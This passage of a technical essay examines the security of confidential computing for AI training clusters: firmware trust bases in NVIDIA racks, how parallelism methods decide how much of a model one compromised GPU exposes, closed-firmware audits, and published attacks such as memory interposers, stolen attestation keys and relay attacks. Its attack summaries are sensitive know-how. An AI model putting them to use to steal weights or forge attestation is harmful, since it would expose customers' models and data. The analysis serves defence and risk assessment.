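NVIDIA publishes approximate file sizes for the firmware of the GB200 switch tray, in its NVOS manual:

| Image | File size |
|---|---:|
| NVOS, including the switch chips' firmware | 2.3 GB |
| BMC | 65 MB |
| BIOS | 17 MB |
| FPGA (reprogrammable logic) | 11 MB |
| CPLD (simpler programmable logic) | 1.6 MB |
| Root of trust | 225 KB |

The NVOS file is about 10,000 times as large as the root of trust's 225 KB file. But a flaw in the root of trust could let an attacker replace much larger programs, while most of the Linux system in NVOS is not involved in forwarding gradients.

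Lines of code are a weak measure for similar reasons. A BMC has 8.9 million lines, far more than the TDX module, yet the customer usually has to trust the TDX module and not the BMC. A line count includes code that never runs on a particular machine, and it doesn't reflect whether the programming language prevents memory errors. The lines in most of the GPU's closed firmware can't be counted.

Line counts are more useful for following the growth of one program over time, as Google's team did with the TDX module.

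### The chance of a flaw in at least one image

Suppose each of n trusted images independently has a chance p of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that none of them has such a flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured p for this firmware. If it were 2%, there would be a 15% chance that at least one of the eight images behind one H100 had an exploitable flaw. If the customer had to trust every image in a rack, including some that NVIDIA's list leaves out, n might be 25, and the chance would be 40%.

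Adding racks barely changes the result. If a cluster of 556 racks had two more images than one rack, n would be 27 and the chance would rise from 40% to 42%. The harm from a flaw would grow much more, though, because a flaw in a shared image affects every copy. A flaw in the GPU firmware would affect all 40,032 GPUs.

Servers of different generations can share a fault. NVIDIA's July 2026 updates for Hopper and Blackwell servers both fix a minor memory leak in the BMC, because the two generations run the same BMC firmware. The leak is a failure to release unneeded memory, which NVIDIA doesn't describe as a security problem, but a security flaw in that firmware would also have affected both generations.

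The images aren't fully independent. In the GB300 list, the compute tray's BMC, the GPU board, the switch tray's BMC and the switch tray's BIOS all come with the same version of the root-of-trust firmware. Different images from one company may also share libraries, tools and mistakes. For 25 images, the chance of at least one flaw is 40% if flaws are independent. It would fall to 2% if the images were always flawed together, though a flaw would then compromise all 25, and rise to 50% if no two could be flawed at once.

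A stolen signing key would break the assumption completely, since a thief could replace every image signed with it. Some images are also more likely to have flaws than others, and attackers concentrate on the ones that look weakest. Giving each image its own probability changes the formula to 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), but the customer would still have to guess every probability.

### The chance of a tampered machine

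The chance of physical tampering grows with the number of machines, because a technician who attaches a probe to one server hasn't touched the others. If each of m machines has an independent chance q of being tampered with, the chance that at least one has been is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At q = 0.01%, that chance is 9.5% for 1,000 machines and 63% for the 10,008 compute trays in 556 racks, where an average of one tray would be tampered with.

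Tampering probably also affects several trays at once. Someone who gets into a rack may reach all 18 compute trays, and someone at a factory may alter a whole batch. Suppose each tray still has a 0.01% chance of being tampered with, but tampering always affects a whole rack. The chance of at least one incident among 556 racks is then only 5.4%, but each incident exposes 72 GPUs instead of four.

An attacker inside the operator's company can also choose the target. If the attacker knows which rack will run a valuable job, or can use the scheduler to put the job on an already compromised rack, the average chance that a tray is compromised is a poor estimate of the customer's risk.

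### What one compromised GPU reveals

The harm from one bad GPU depends on how the customer has divided the model. The main methods are:

- Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch.
- Tensor parallelism splits every layer among several GPUs, which compute their parts at the same time.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU one or more whole layers and passes results from one GPU to the next.
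- Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores a small share of every layer on each GPU. Before computing a layer, each GPU collects the missing shares from the others, and it discards them afterwards.

Suppose a model has 64 equal layers and the customer trains it on 64 GPUs:

| Method | Weights stored on one GPU | Weights it handles in one training step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 100% |
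| Tensor parallelism, each layer split 64 ways | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Pipeline parallelism, one layer per GPU | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| FSDP across 64 GPUs | 1.6% | 100%, one layer at a time |
| Each layer split 8 ways, with FSDP across 8 GPUs | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Under FSDP, an attacker who controls one GPU can see the whole model even though that GPU stores less than 2% of it. Encrypting NVLink doesn't prevent this, because FSDP requires the other GPUs to send their shares to the compromised GPU.

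The attacker still has to save or send out the data that passes through the GPU. If the model has 400 billion weights of two bytes each, it takes up 800 GB, or 12.5 GB per layer. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and needs much of it for training. The attacker could copy a few layers in each training step until the copy is complete. The weights would change slightly between steps, so the stolen copy would mix several versions of the model, but the differences would probably be small late in a run.

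With tensor or pipeline parallelism, the attacker would need to control many GPUs to get the whole model. Tampering with one four-GPU Vera Rubin tray would expose 6.25% of the weights in this 64-GPU example. A firmware flaw that affected all the GPUs would still expose the whole model.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Aubrey describes expert parallelism, in which the experts may be on different GPUs. A compromised GPU would reveal its own experts, any parts of the model it shares with other GPUs, and the intermediate results they send to it.

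The first GPU in a pipeline receives the training text itself, while later GPUs mostly receive intermediate results. An attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the text from those results. Under data parallelism or FSDP, each GPU receives its own part of every batch, so one compromised GPU among 64 would directly expose about 1.6% of the training data.

None of these methods limits the damage if the attacker wants to alter the model. False gradients from one GPU enter the total that the other copies of the model use. In a pipeline, a wrong result from one layer affects every layer after it. One bad GPU can corrupt the whole run, even if it can read only a small part of the weights.

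The parallelism method also determines how much of the model one tampered machine exposes. If there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 1,000 machines has been tampered with, then under FSDP there is also a 9.5% chance that an attacker can read the whole model. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, that is the chance that an attacker can read part of it.

### Different firmware versions during an update

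A cluster rarely runs only one version of each image. Updating a Hopper server from the previous release takes about 80 minutes when its parts update in parallel, according to NVIDIA's guide. An operator who updated 1,000 servers in groups of 20 would need nearly three days, even if nothing went wrong. Replacement parts may also come with older firmware.

During those days the verifier has to accept both versions or reject some servers. If the new version fixes a security flaw, accepting both leaves the customer exposed until the last server is updated. Under FSDP, one outdated GPU is enough to expose the model. The operator also decides which servers to update first, so a malicious operator could leave one outdated.

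A customer can give the operator a deadline to update firmware, after which the verifier rejects the old version. One server that misses the deadline may delay a large job, since a run that needs 1,000 servers can't start with 999. A running job has to stop before its GPUs can reset and load new firmware, so customers may be tempted to put off an update until the run ends.

Mixing versions can also cause faults. NVIDIA tells GB300 owners to update every compute node and NVSwitch in a rack to release 1.0.5 or later, because the feature that recovers failed NVLink connections may behave unexpectedly in a partly updated rack. Aubrey says Vera Rubin's switches can update their software while jobs keep running and can reroute traffic around a switch that is offline. This avoids interruptions, but traffic from one training run could then pass through switches with different versions. If the switches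 turn out to be part of the trusted base, the customer would have to check them again after each update.

The verifier also has to reject combinations of firmware versions that NVIDIA never released. An NVIDIA list for GB200 racks includes four system releases, which contain three versions of the GPU firmware, three of the BIOS and two of the BMC firmware. A verifier that checked each part against a separate list of acceptable versions would allow 18 combinations, although at most four came from a release. The others aren't necessarily unsafe, but NVIDIA may never have tested them. The verifier can reject them by checking that all the versions belong to the same release.

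Reference values aren't available for every part. The GB300 list includes signed reference files for the main compute-tray firmware, the ConnectX-8 cards, NVOS, and the switch tray's BMC and BIOS. It lists none for the switch tray's CPLDs, the power shelves or the BlueField-3 image. To check those parts for outdated firmware, a customer would need another source of expected values or have to rely on the operator's update records.

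## Closed firmware and what a signed measurement proves

When a GPU passes attestation, the customer learns that its firmware is what NVIDIA signed. Attestation gives no evidence that the firmware does what NVIDIA's documentation describes or that it is free of exploitable flaws. That evidence has to come from people who have read or attacked the code, and outsiders can't read most of the code in a GPU or a switch.

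### Genuine firmware can still be unsafe

Firmware can have a valid signed measurement and still be vulnerable. In 2025 Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the latest production release of Intel's TDX module that let a malicious host take over a confidential VM. A server running that release had the expected hash, a genuine signature and the newest version number, so a verifier would have correctly reported that the firmware was Intel's even though the customer was exposed to the attack.

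Attestation helps against a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. Intel gives each trusted component a security version number and raises that number with the fix. Intel can then have attestation report older versions as less secure. This protects customers from flaws Intel knows about, but not from those known only to an attacker.

Testing whether a GPU's firmware matches its documentation is hard because so little documentation exists. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GPU's security processors appear in NVIDIA's overviews only in diagrams. The company's patents include more detail, but in abstract language meant to cover many possible designs.

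NVIDIA conflates the three claims in its marketing. In its announcement that Vera Rubin was entering full production, NVIDIA says hardware-level attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof". Attestation can reveal that someone replaced the firmware before start-up, but it doesn't prevent tampering, and it wouldn't detect an attacker who exploited a flaw to take over genuine firmware.

### Why reading the source is not enough

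Publishing firmware source code would help outsiders check what the firmware does, but it would not be enough, because the processor runs a binary that a compiler produces from the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can insert a backdoor that someone would not find even by reading every line of the source.

Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a C compiler that recognized the source code of Unix's login program and added a second password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version. After building this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler it built from the clean source would still contain them.

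Thompson used a compiler as his example, but he wrote that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode would also work, and that a well-installed bug in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". This applies to Intel's servers, because a customer can read the whole TDX module but not the microcode or MCHECK.

David A. Wheeler's PhD dissertation describes a defense against malicious compilers, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler isn't malicious and always produces the same output from the same input, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's own binary byte for byte. The method needs the compiler's source and a second compiler that doesn't contain the same malicious code, and it can't detect malicious microcode.

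Source and binary can also differ by accident. The TDX module contains short passages of assembly language, and programmers must tell the compiler which registers each passage changes. If they leave one out, the compiler may assume it still holds its old value. Swidowski and colleagues noticed that Intel had corrected such an omission in a function that fills memory, and then found similar omissions in several other functions. A reviewer who checked only the logic of the source could easily miss them.

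### What outsiders can read

| Part | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | TDX module and its loaders | Microcode and MCHECK |
| NVIDIA GPU | Kernel drivers and local verifier | Device firmware, CUDA runtime and user-mode driver |
| NVLink switches | Linux kernel used in NVOS | Switch-chip firmware and Fabric Manager |
| Network cards and DPUs | Linux drivers | Device firmware |
| BMC and start-up firmware | OpenBMC, where the maker uses it | Most commercial firmware |
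| Schedulers and key services | Kubernetes, Slurm and Confidential Containers | NVIDIA's remote verification service |

The software that directs a cluster is mostly open, but the devices that handle weights and gradients run mostly closed code, even with NVIDIA's open drivers. NVIDIA's driver guide says that Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open kernel modules, but the parts of the driver outside the kernel are the same whichever kernel modules the customer installs. An NVIDIA representative said in the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* that they were not aware of any plans to publish source for other parts of the GPU driver stack.

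### Joint reviews of Intel TDX

The TDX module has probably had more published scrutiny than any other part in the table. Google Project Zero (2023), the company's team for finding unknown flaws, reviewed the version 1.0 code with Google Cloud and Intel before its release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. One could have let an attacker run code in a highly privileged mode of the processor and compromise every confidential VM on the machine. SecurityWeek reported that only two of the ten were memory-safety errors and that logic errors were the most common kind. Intel dealt with all ten before the processors went on sale.

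Microsoft and Intel then reviewed version 1.5 and listed six vulnerabilities. Google's second review, also of version 1.5, found the five that Swidowski and colleagues reported in 2026. That review also produced 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

The counts show that one expert review doesn't find everything. The reviews covered different code with different tools, so the counts don't show whether the module is getting safer. Besides MCHECK, the last review left out the quoting enclave and attacks based on observing which memory addresses a VM uses.

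Searching for flaws also takes much less work when the source code is published. The Google team asked Gemini, its language model, to look for Spectre flaws, in which a processor guesses wrongly what to run next and leaks data before it corrects itself. Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, which the team narrowed to 16 plausible cases in about three days. Of these, Intel had already fixed nine, five were new, and two would have worked only on different hardware. The five new cases led to three entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

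That experiment used a 2025 model that could not take in the module's source and specifications at once. Newer models should do better, for both attackers and defenders. Keeping firmware closed slows both groups, but an attacker who steals the source has an advantage over outside researchers who have never seen it.

A joint review of the GPU's firmware would give customers much better evidence than they have now. Reviewers could find out which processor signs attestation reports, what the visible registers do and how CUDA's encryption works. A review of the NVLink switches and the GPUs' link hardware could show whether the GPUs detect altered packets and who creates their keys. Neither review would show that the firmware was free of flaws, and each new release would need another review.

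### Audits of closed firmware

A vendor that won't publish its source code may still show it to an auditor under contract. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, launched the S.A.F.E. program to standardize such audits. The group named AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix as participants.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, a security company that works as an auditor. The vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The auditor works out which attacks matter and then reviews the product at one of three levels. The lowest covers flaws in a single component, the middle adds interactions between components, and the highest adds physical attacks. In one recent audit at the highest level, NCC Group tried to make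 a device's main chip skip its firmware checks by disturbing it electrically or by similar means, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

The auditor gives the vendor a detailed private report and tests the fixes. The vendor can also ask for a short public report, which the auditor may refuse to write if the vendor held back too much information. The vendor decides whether to publish anything, so a customer who finds no report can't tell whether the firmware failed badly or nobody examined it.

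S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, and a published report may list flaws that the vendor has not fixed. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes S.O.L.I.D., a newer set of design requirements meant to address this. An auditor can test a product against those requirements and report that it meets them, whereas a S.A.F.E. report alone might show only that a review took place.

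The program can cover GPUs, and Microsoft cites an early short report on AMD's MI300X. For an NVLink switch, a middle-level audit would be the most useful, because the important questions concern keys and messages that pass between devices. The customer would still have to take the auditor's word for the answers, since the detailed report stays private. The report would also apply to only one firmware version. For later releases, the auditor concentrates on the changes.

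### Open roots of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into a CPU, GPU or storage device. Its circuit design and firmware are public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts it.

Microsoft had Caliptra audited under S.A.F.E., and the resulting report is one of the few that show what such an audit finds. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) report 26 findings from 30 person-days of work. They rated two as high risk, five as medium, six as low and 13 as informational. Within weeks the developers had fixed all but one informational finding, whose risk they accepted.

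One of the high-risk flaws undermined even the claim that a chip runs the firmware its maker signed. Caliptra shared a hashing unit with the rest of the chip, and a gap in the locking let both use it at once. A malicious part of the chip could have made Caliptra check a clean firmware image and then load a malicious one. Any closed root of trust could contain a similar flaw, and outsiders would be much less likely to find it.

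The auditors approved of the developers' choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. But the firmware contained hundreds of passages that turn off some of Rust's checks, too many for the auditors to review in the time they had. They also noted that, in the design they examined, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra could not measure that part, so the trusted base had to include it. They urged the developers to finish a mode in which Caliptra loads its own firmware.

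OpenTitan is another open root of trust, and its first version is a separate chip made by Nuvoton. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to deploy it in its data centers later that year. Anyone may inspect the design, run its tests or have the chip made elsewhere. Google runs more than 40,000 tests on the design each night.

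Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, have also attacked the finished chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how they opened it, fired lasers at it to cause errors and looked for secrets in its physical emissions. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the work led to several hardening measures. Other laboratories can repeat the tests because the project publishes its tools.

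An open chip like OpenTitan could in principle replace the closed external root of trust on NVIDIA's boards, and Caliptra could do the equivalent job inside a GPU or switch. Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, Caliptra is to go into Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips. NVIDIA helps govern the project, but a customer would have to ask whether a particular NVIDIA chip contains Caliptra.

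Either design would let outsiders examine how a device protects its identity key and checks the first firmware it loads, but not the much larger programs that start afterwards, such as the GPU's management firmware. A published circuit design also can't prove that the factory built that circuit. This is Thompson's problem again, with the factory and its design software in place of the compiler.

### OpenBMC and the limits of a single signature

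OpenBMC is open-source firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). It matters most on bare-metal machines, where the customer may have to trust the BMC, and it could help an operator check the controllers in a switch tray. Moore's research found flaws in OpenBMC even though its code is open.

Measurements of BMC firmware can also be coarse. According to talk summaries that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published before an October conference, a BMC's bootloader checks the firmware as one large signed image. A verifier that has only the hash of the whole image can't determine which version of a web server or encryption library is inside. Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense propose measuring each software package separately. The device would combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, which lets it prove with a short message that a package belongs to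 the image.

If someone discovered a flaw in a library, a verifier could then search the whole cluster for that library. A verifier could apply the same method to NVOS to learn which routing software a switch tray runs. The method would help little with a GPU unless NVIDIA divided the GPU's firmware into packages and said what each one contained.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Intel publishes the source of the TDX module with a reproducible build, so a customer can compile it and check that the hash in an attestation report matches code that people have read. Otherwise, a vendor could publish harmless source code and ship a binary built from different code.

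Customers can already compile NVIDIA's kernel drivers themselves and include the result in the VM's measurement. They can't do this for the GPU's firmware because they don't have the source. An auditor who does have it could build the firmware, confirm that its hash matched the one in NVIDIA's reference values, and publish that fact without releasing the source. Customers would then know that the auditor had reviewed the code their GPUs run.

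Public logs deal with a different danger, a special version of the firmware made for one victim. For Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its customers' AI requests on Apple's servers, Apple records each production release in a log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in the log. Apple also publishes the software, mostly as compiled binaries, so researchers can examine it.

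NVIDIA could give one cloud operator a malicious GPU firmware image with a valid signature and matching reference values, and other customers might never find out. If every verifier accepted only firmware listed in a public log, NVIDIA would have to leave a permanent record of the image. Independent observers would still need to confirm that the log showed everyone the same entries.

A log works with closed firmware because it can record a binary's hash even if nobody outside the vendor understands the binary. But customers can't learn from the hash what the binary does. The log would be more useful if NVIDIA published every binary alongside its hash, as it already does for the part of the GPU's management firmware that goes into Linux. Researchers could then compare a suspicious release with the one before it.

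### One company for the whole rack

NVIDIA (2026) lists its own CPU, GPU, NVLink switch, network card, DPU and Ethernet switch as parts of the Vera Rubin platform. Other companies still supply some firmware for NVIDIA's racks, mostly for parts outside the trusted base. AMI, for example, offers boot and BMC firmware for the GB200 and GB300 racks.

As with its GPUs, NVIDIA vouches for its network devices and also provides their reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 rack list a firmware bundle and its file of reference values under nearly the same name and version number. If NVIDIA released a bad image by mistake, the image would still pass verification because it would match the reference values released with it.

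The arrangement has advantages. A customer knows whom to hold responsible when something breaks, whereas with several suppliers, two could blame each other for a flaw in how their devices exchange keys. NVIDIA can also test the parts together and update them as a set, and it can afford a strong security team. In NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, that team reports finding 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and building nine working exploits.

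A single vendor may also find it easier to attest a whole rack. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA described the company's solution for confidential computing across several machines and the problems it had met. Companies implement the attestation standards inconsistently, and the standards for attestation policies have gaps. The verifier also needs proof that the rack's parts belong together. Otherwise an attacker could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU in another rack and present that GPU's response as evidence for a fake one. A company that designs every part can build in that proof without waiting for its competitors to agree.

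Using fewer vendors can lower the chance that weights are exposed. Weights appear in plaintext on both the CPU and the GPU, so a customer with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU is exposed if either company loses control of its signing keys. Suppose each company that signs trusted code has an independent 1% chance of such a loss during a training run. The chance of at least one loss is then about 3% with three companies and 2% with two. A second vendor reduces the risk only if it checks the first or keeps the first from seeing plaintext.

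A single-vendor rack lacks that second kind of protection. A malicious GPU has to send stolen weights out of the building. If another company made the network card and DPU, their firmware might block or report the unexpected traffic. In a Vera Rubin rack, one compromised signing authority could sign both the firmware that steals the weights and the firmware that lets them leave. Astra's control over a server's network cards would make the DPU a valuable target for the same attacker.

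The signing authority could fail by mistake, by theft or under orders. Mistakes are common. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), an Intel survey, selects five significant hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 alone. In 2022 an extortion group stole and leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to sign Windows malware. Those certificates were not for GPU firmware, but NVIDIA has to protect its firmware keys from the same kind of attacker.

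A government could also order a vendor to sign altered software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to create a version of the iPhone's software that would help the FBI guess a passcode. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in. A similar order for GPU firmware might forbid NVIDIA from disclosing it. The firmware would pass attestation as genuine because NVIDIA would have signed it.

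Customers can reduce their dependence on one authority without changing the hardware. A verifier could accept a firmware hash only if it appeared in NVIDIA's reference values, in a public log and in a signed report from an independent auditor. Someone who stole NVIDIA's keys would then have to deceive the auditor too. But urgent security fixes would have to wait for the auditor, so the customer would need a rule for emergencies.

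Device identities could also become less dependent on the vendor. A talk listed by CHIPS Alliance describes a way for operators and tenants to install their own identity certificates on a device. The device creates a new key and proves that the key belongs to the same hardware as the vendor's original identity. The customer must trust the vendor's certificate for this first step, but can then recognize the device by the certificate the customer installed. The device still runs whatever firmware the vendor's key has signed.

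## What isolation still means against each kind of attacker

Confidential computing protects a training run well from other tenants, and fairly well from intruders and administrators who control the host but never open the server. An attacker who controls the host and can also reach the hardware can defeat Intel's version with about $159 worth of parts. Someone who can sign CPU or GPU firmware may be able to defeat confidential computing without physical access to the server.

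### Another tenant

Another tenant controls the software in its own VM and the GPUs assigned to it. Its VM may share a CPU, a network card or a rack's NVLink switches with the customer's VM. The tenant can't change the host, the firmware or the partitions unless it finds a flaw in one of them.

The GPU is fairly easy to protect from other tenants because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, NVIDIA's confidential modes don't share a GPU among VMs. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, attacks that spy on a GPU through its caches or inject code into it typically assume the attacker has direct access to the victim's GPU. Another tenant doesn't have that access during the run.

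A shared CPU gives a malicious tenant more ways to attack. Swidowski and colleagues describe an attack from inside a confidential VM on Intel's TDX module, which carries out certain privileged instructions for the VM. A malicious VM could train the CPU's branch predictor so that the module briefly read memory it shouldn't, then infer one bit of that memory from the state of the cache. Repeating the attack could reveal the module's memory bit by bit, which is dangerous because the module works with cryptographic keys. Intel has fixed the leaks the team reported.

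Isolation from other tenants depends on up-to-date firmware and on the operator assigning GPUs and partitions correctly. A customer who rents whole servers or racks avoids most hardware sharing.

### A remote intruder in the host

An attacker who breaks in over the network can take over the host's operating system and hypervisor. From there they may reach the BMC, the start-up firmware, the network cards and the scheduler. Confidential computing was designed to defend against this attacker, who should be able to stop the run and observe its timing but not read or alter it.

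AMD's processors have repeatedly fallen short of that standard. The FABRICKED attack by Schlüter and colleagues, which uses malicious start-up firmware, worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack that misuses the CPU's internal network. It redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but the table that protects VM memory remains uninitialized. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge its attestation reports.

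*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the security processor, then exploited weak access controls to read the seed from the chip's fuses. An update might prevent further thefts, but it probably can't replace a seed that an attacker has already copied. As the title suggests, a compromised processor could still appear fully updated.

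Prompt updates help against most other flaws. AMD released its FABRICKED fixes for server processors in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. A customer who always required the newest firmware could have had the fix months before the flaw became public. But an update won't stop every leak, because the host still shares physical hardware with the confidential VM, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out.

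### A cloud administrator

An administrator is authorized to use most of the systems an intruder has to break into. The administrator can also choose which server runs a job, delay firmware updates and perhaps delete the logs that would reveal an attack.

The CPU and GPU should resist an administrator's software as well as they resist an intruder's. The customer's own arrangements matter more against an administrator, above all keeping key release and minimum firmware versions outside the administrator's control.

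### A technician with physical access

A technician can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The published interposer attacks described here also need control of the host's software, so the technician needs administrative access or an accomplice who has it.

They exploit a compromise in how server CPUs encrypt memory. To store data P at address a, the CPU computes a ciphertext C = E(K, a, P), where K is a secret key. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker can learn to recognize it. Old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly if an attacker puts it back.

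Intel's earlier SGX enclaves for PCs varied the encryption on every write. Server designs gave up this stronger protection to cover far more memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel discontinued the PC enclaves partly for performance reasons, and that a fix for servers would require changes to the CPU's encryption hardware.

In 2025, researchers used an attack called WireTap to record encrypted traffic on DDR4, an older type of server memory, and break SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. Three other attacks show how cheap the equipment has become:

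| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the interposer does | Systems attacked |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The DDRop figure covers parts for one device when someone builds ten, and excludes labor and research.

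Like BadRAM, Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory, but it starts doing so after the server's start-up checks have finished. According to Keysight (2025), the researchers used it against AMD's attestation by capturing the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate VM and putting it back while a malicious VM was starting. The security processor then attested the malicious VM as genuine.

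*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The team built its interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and soldering irons. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. The team's equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

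The researchers mainly targeted the key that Intel certifies for each machine's attestation. When the CPU signs with this key, it fills a table with calculated values, then looks up entries according to the bits of a secret number. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the CPU wrote them and learned the secret bits by seeing which entries it read back. A single signature was enough to recover the key. They could then sign a report for any software on any computer, and Intel's verification would treat it as coming from an up-to-date machine.

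The team also ran GPU workloads outside any protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't have to steal a GPU's key. The forged CPU report hid that no confidential VM was connected to that GPU.

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, can change what a server does as well as observe it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. The interposer causes an error in a write command, so the memory module discards it. The interposer then blocks the module's error signal, and the CPU reads old data as if it were new.

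*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer to attack the TDX module. When the module creates a page table for a VM, it fills the table with empty entries. The interposer discards those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared earlier stay in place. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the server.

They used this access in two ways. In TDX's default mode, they switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. If attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. They also gave their own malicious VM the launch measurement of a trusted one, so a genuine CPU signed a false report. TDX's stronger integrity mode prevents the debug attack but not the false report.

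None of these devices reads the GPU's own memory, which is inside the GPU's package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* treats opening the package as a sophisticated attack that is likely to destroy the chip. But the confidential VM holds the secret from which the GPU's session keys are derived, so an attacker who can read the VM's memory can decrypt the traffic between the VM and the GPU.

### What the vendors promise about physical attacks

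NVIDIA explicitly includes attacks that use memory interposers among the basic physical attacks it promises to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code".

The CPU makers make no such promise. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but still considers such attacks out of scope. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an attack by De Meulemeester and others.

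NVIDIA's promise about DDR memory therefore depends on CPU vendors that don't make the same promise. The white paper says that the VM's data in host memory relies on the CPU vendor's protection. On Intel and AMD servers, the system as a whole does not resist memory interposers, although a customer who read only NVIDIA's threat model could reasonably conclude that it does.

A vendor may mitigate an attack that it considers outside its threat model, as AMD did with the physical attack it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But for memory interposers, customers currently have to rely mainly on locks, cameras and hardware inspections. DDRop takes only minutes to install, and afterwards the attacker can work entirely through software.

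### Stolen keys in a cluster

In a cluster, a stolen attestation key can harm a customer even if nobody has opened that customer's servers. If the verifier accepts any up-to-date Intel CPU, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use it to sign a report for a fake worker in the customer's job. If the job shares weights through FSDP, that worker would receive the whole model.

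The risk therefore depends on how many CPUs the verifier would accept as well as how many the cluster contains. Guarding a cluster of 1,000 servers well does little good if the verifier also accepts every similar server in the world.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved CPUs in secure locations, so that an attacker would have to extract a key from one of the listed machines. They also suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data center, which is also the aim of *Proof of Cloud* (2025). *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse particular machines.

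All these measures rely on somebody outside the chip, because a CPU can prove that it holds a certain key but not that its room is locked. The customer has to trust whoever checked the room and made the list, often the cloud operator that confidential computing was supposed to exclude from the trusted computing base.

These attacks targeted Intel and AMD servers. They don't show whether the NVIDIA CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have the same weakness.

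### Genuine devices that answer for absent ones

In a relay attack, a false machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns the device's answer. A fresh random challenge proves the answer is recent, but not that it came from the machine that will receive the secrets. In a substitution attack, someone replaces one part of an approved system with another that may also be genuine.

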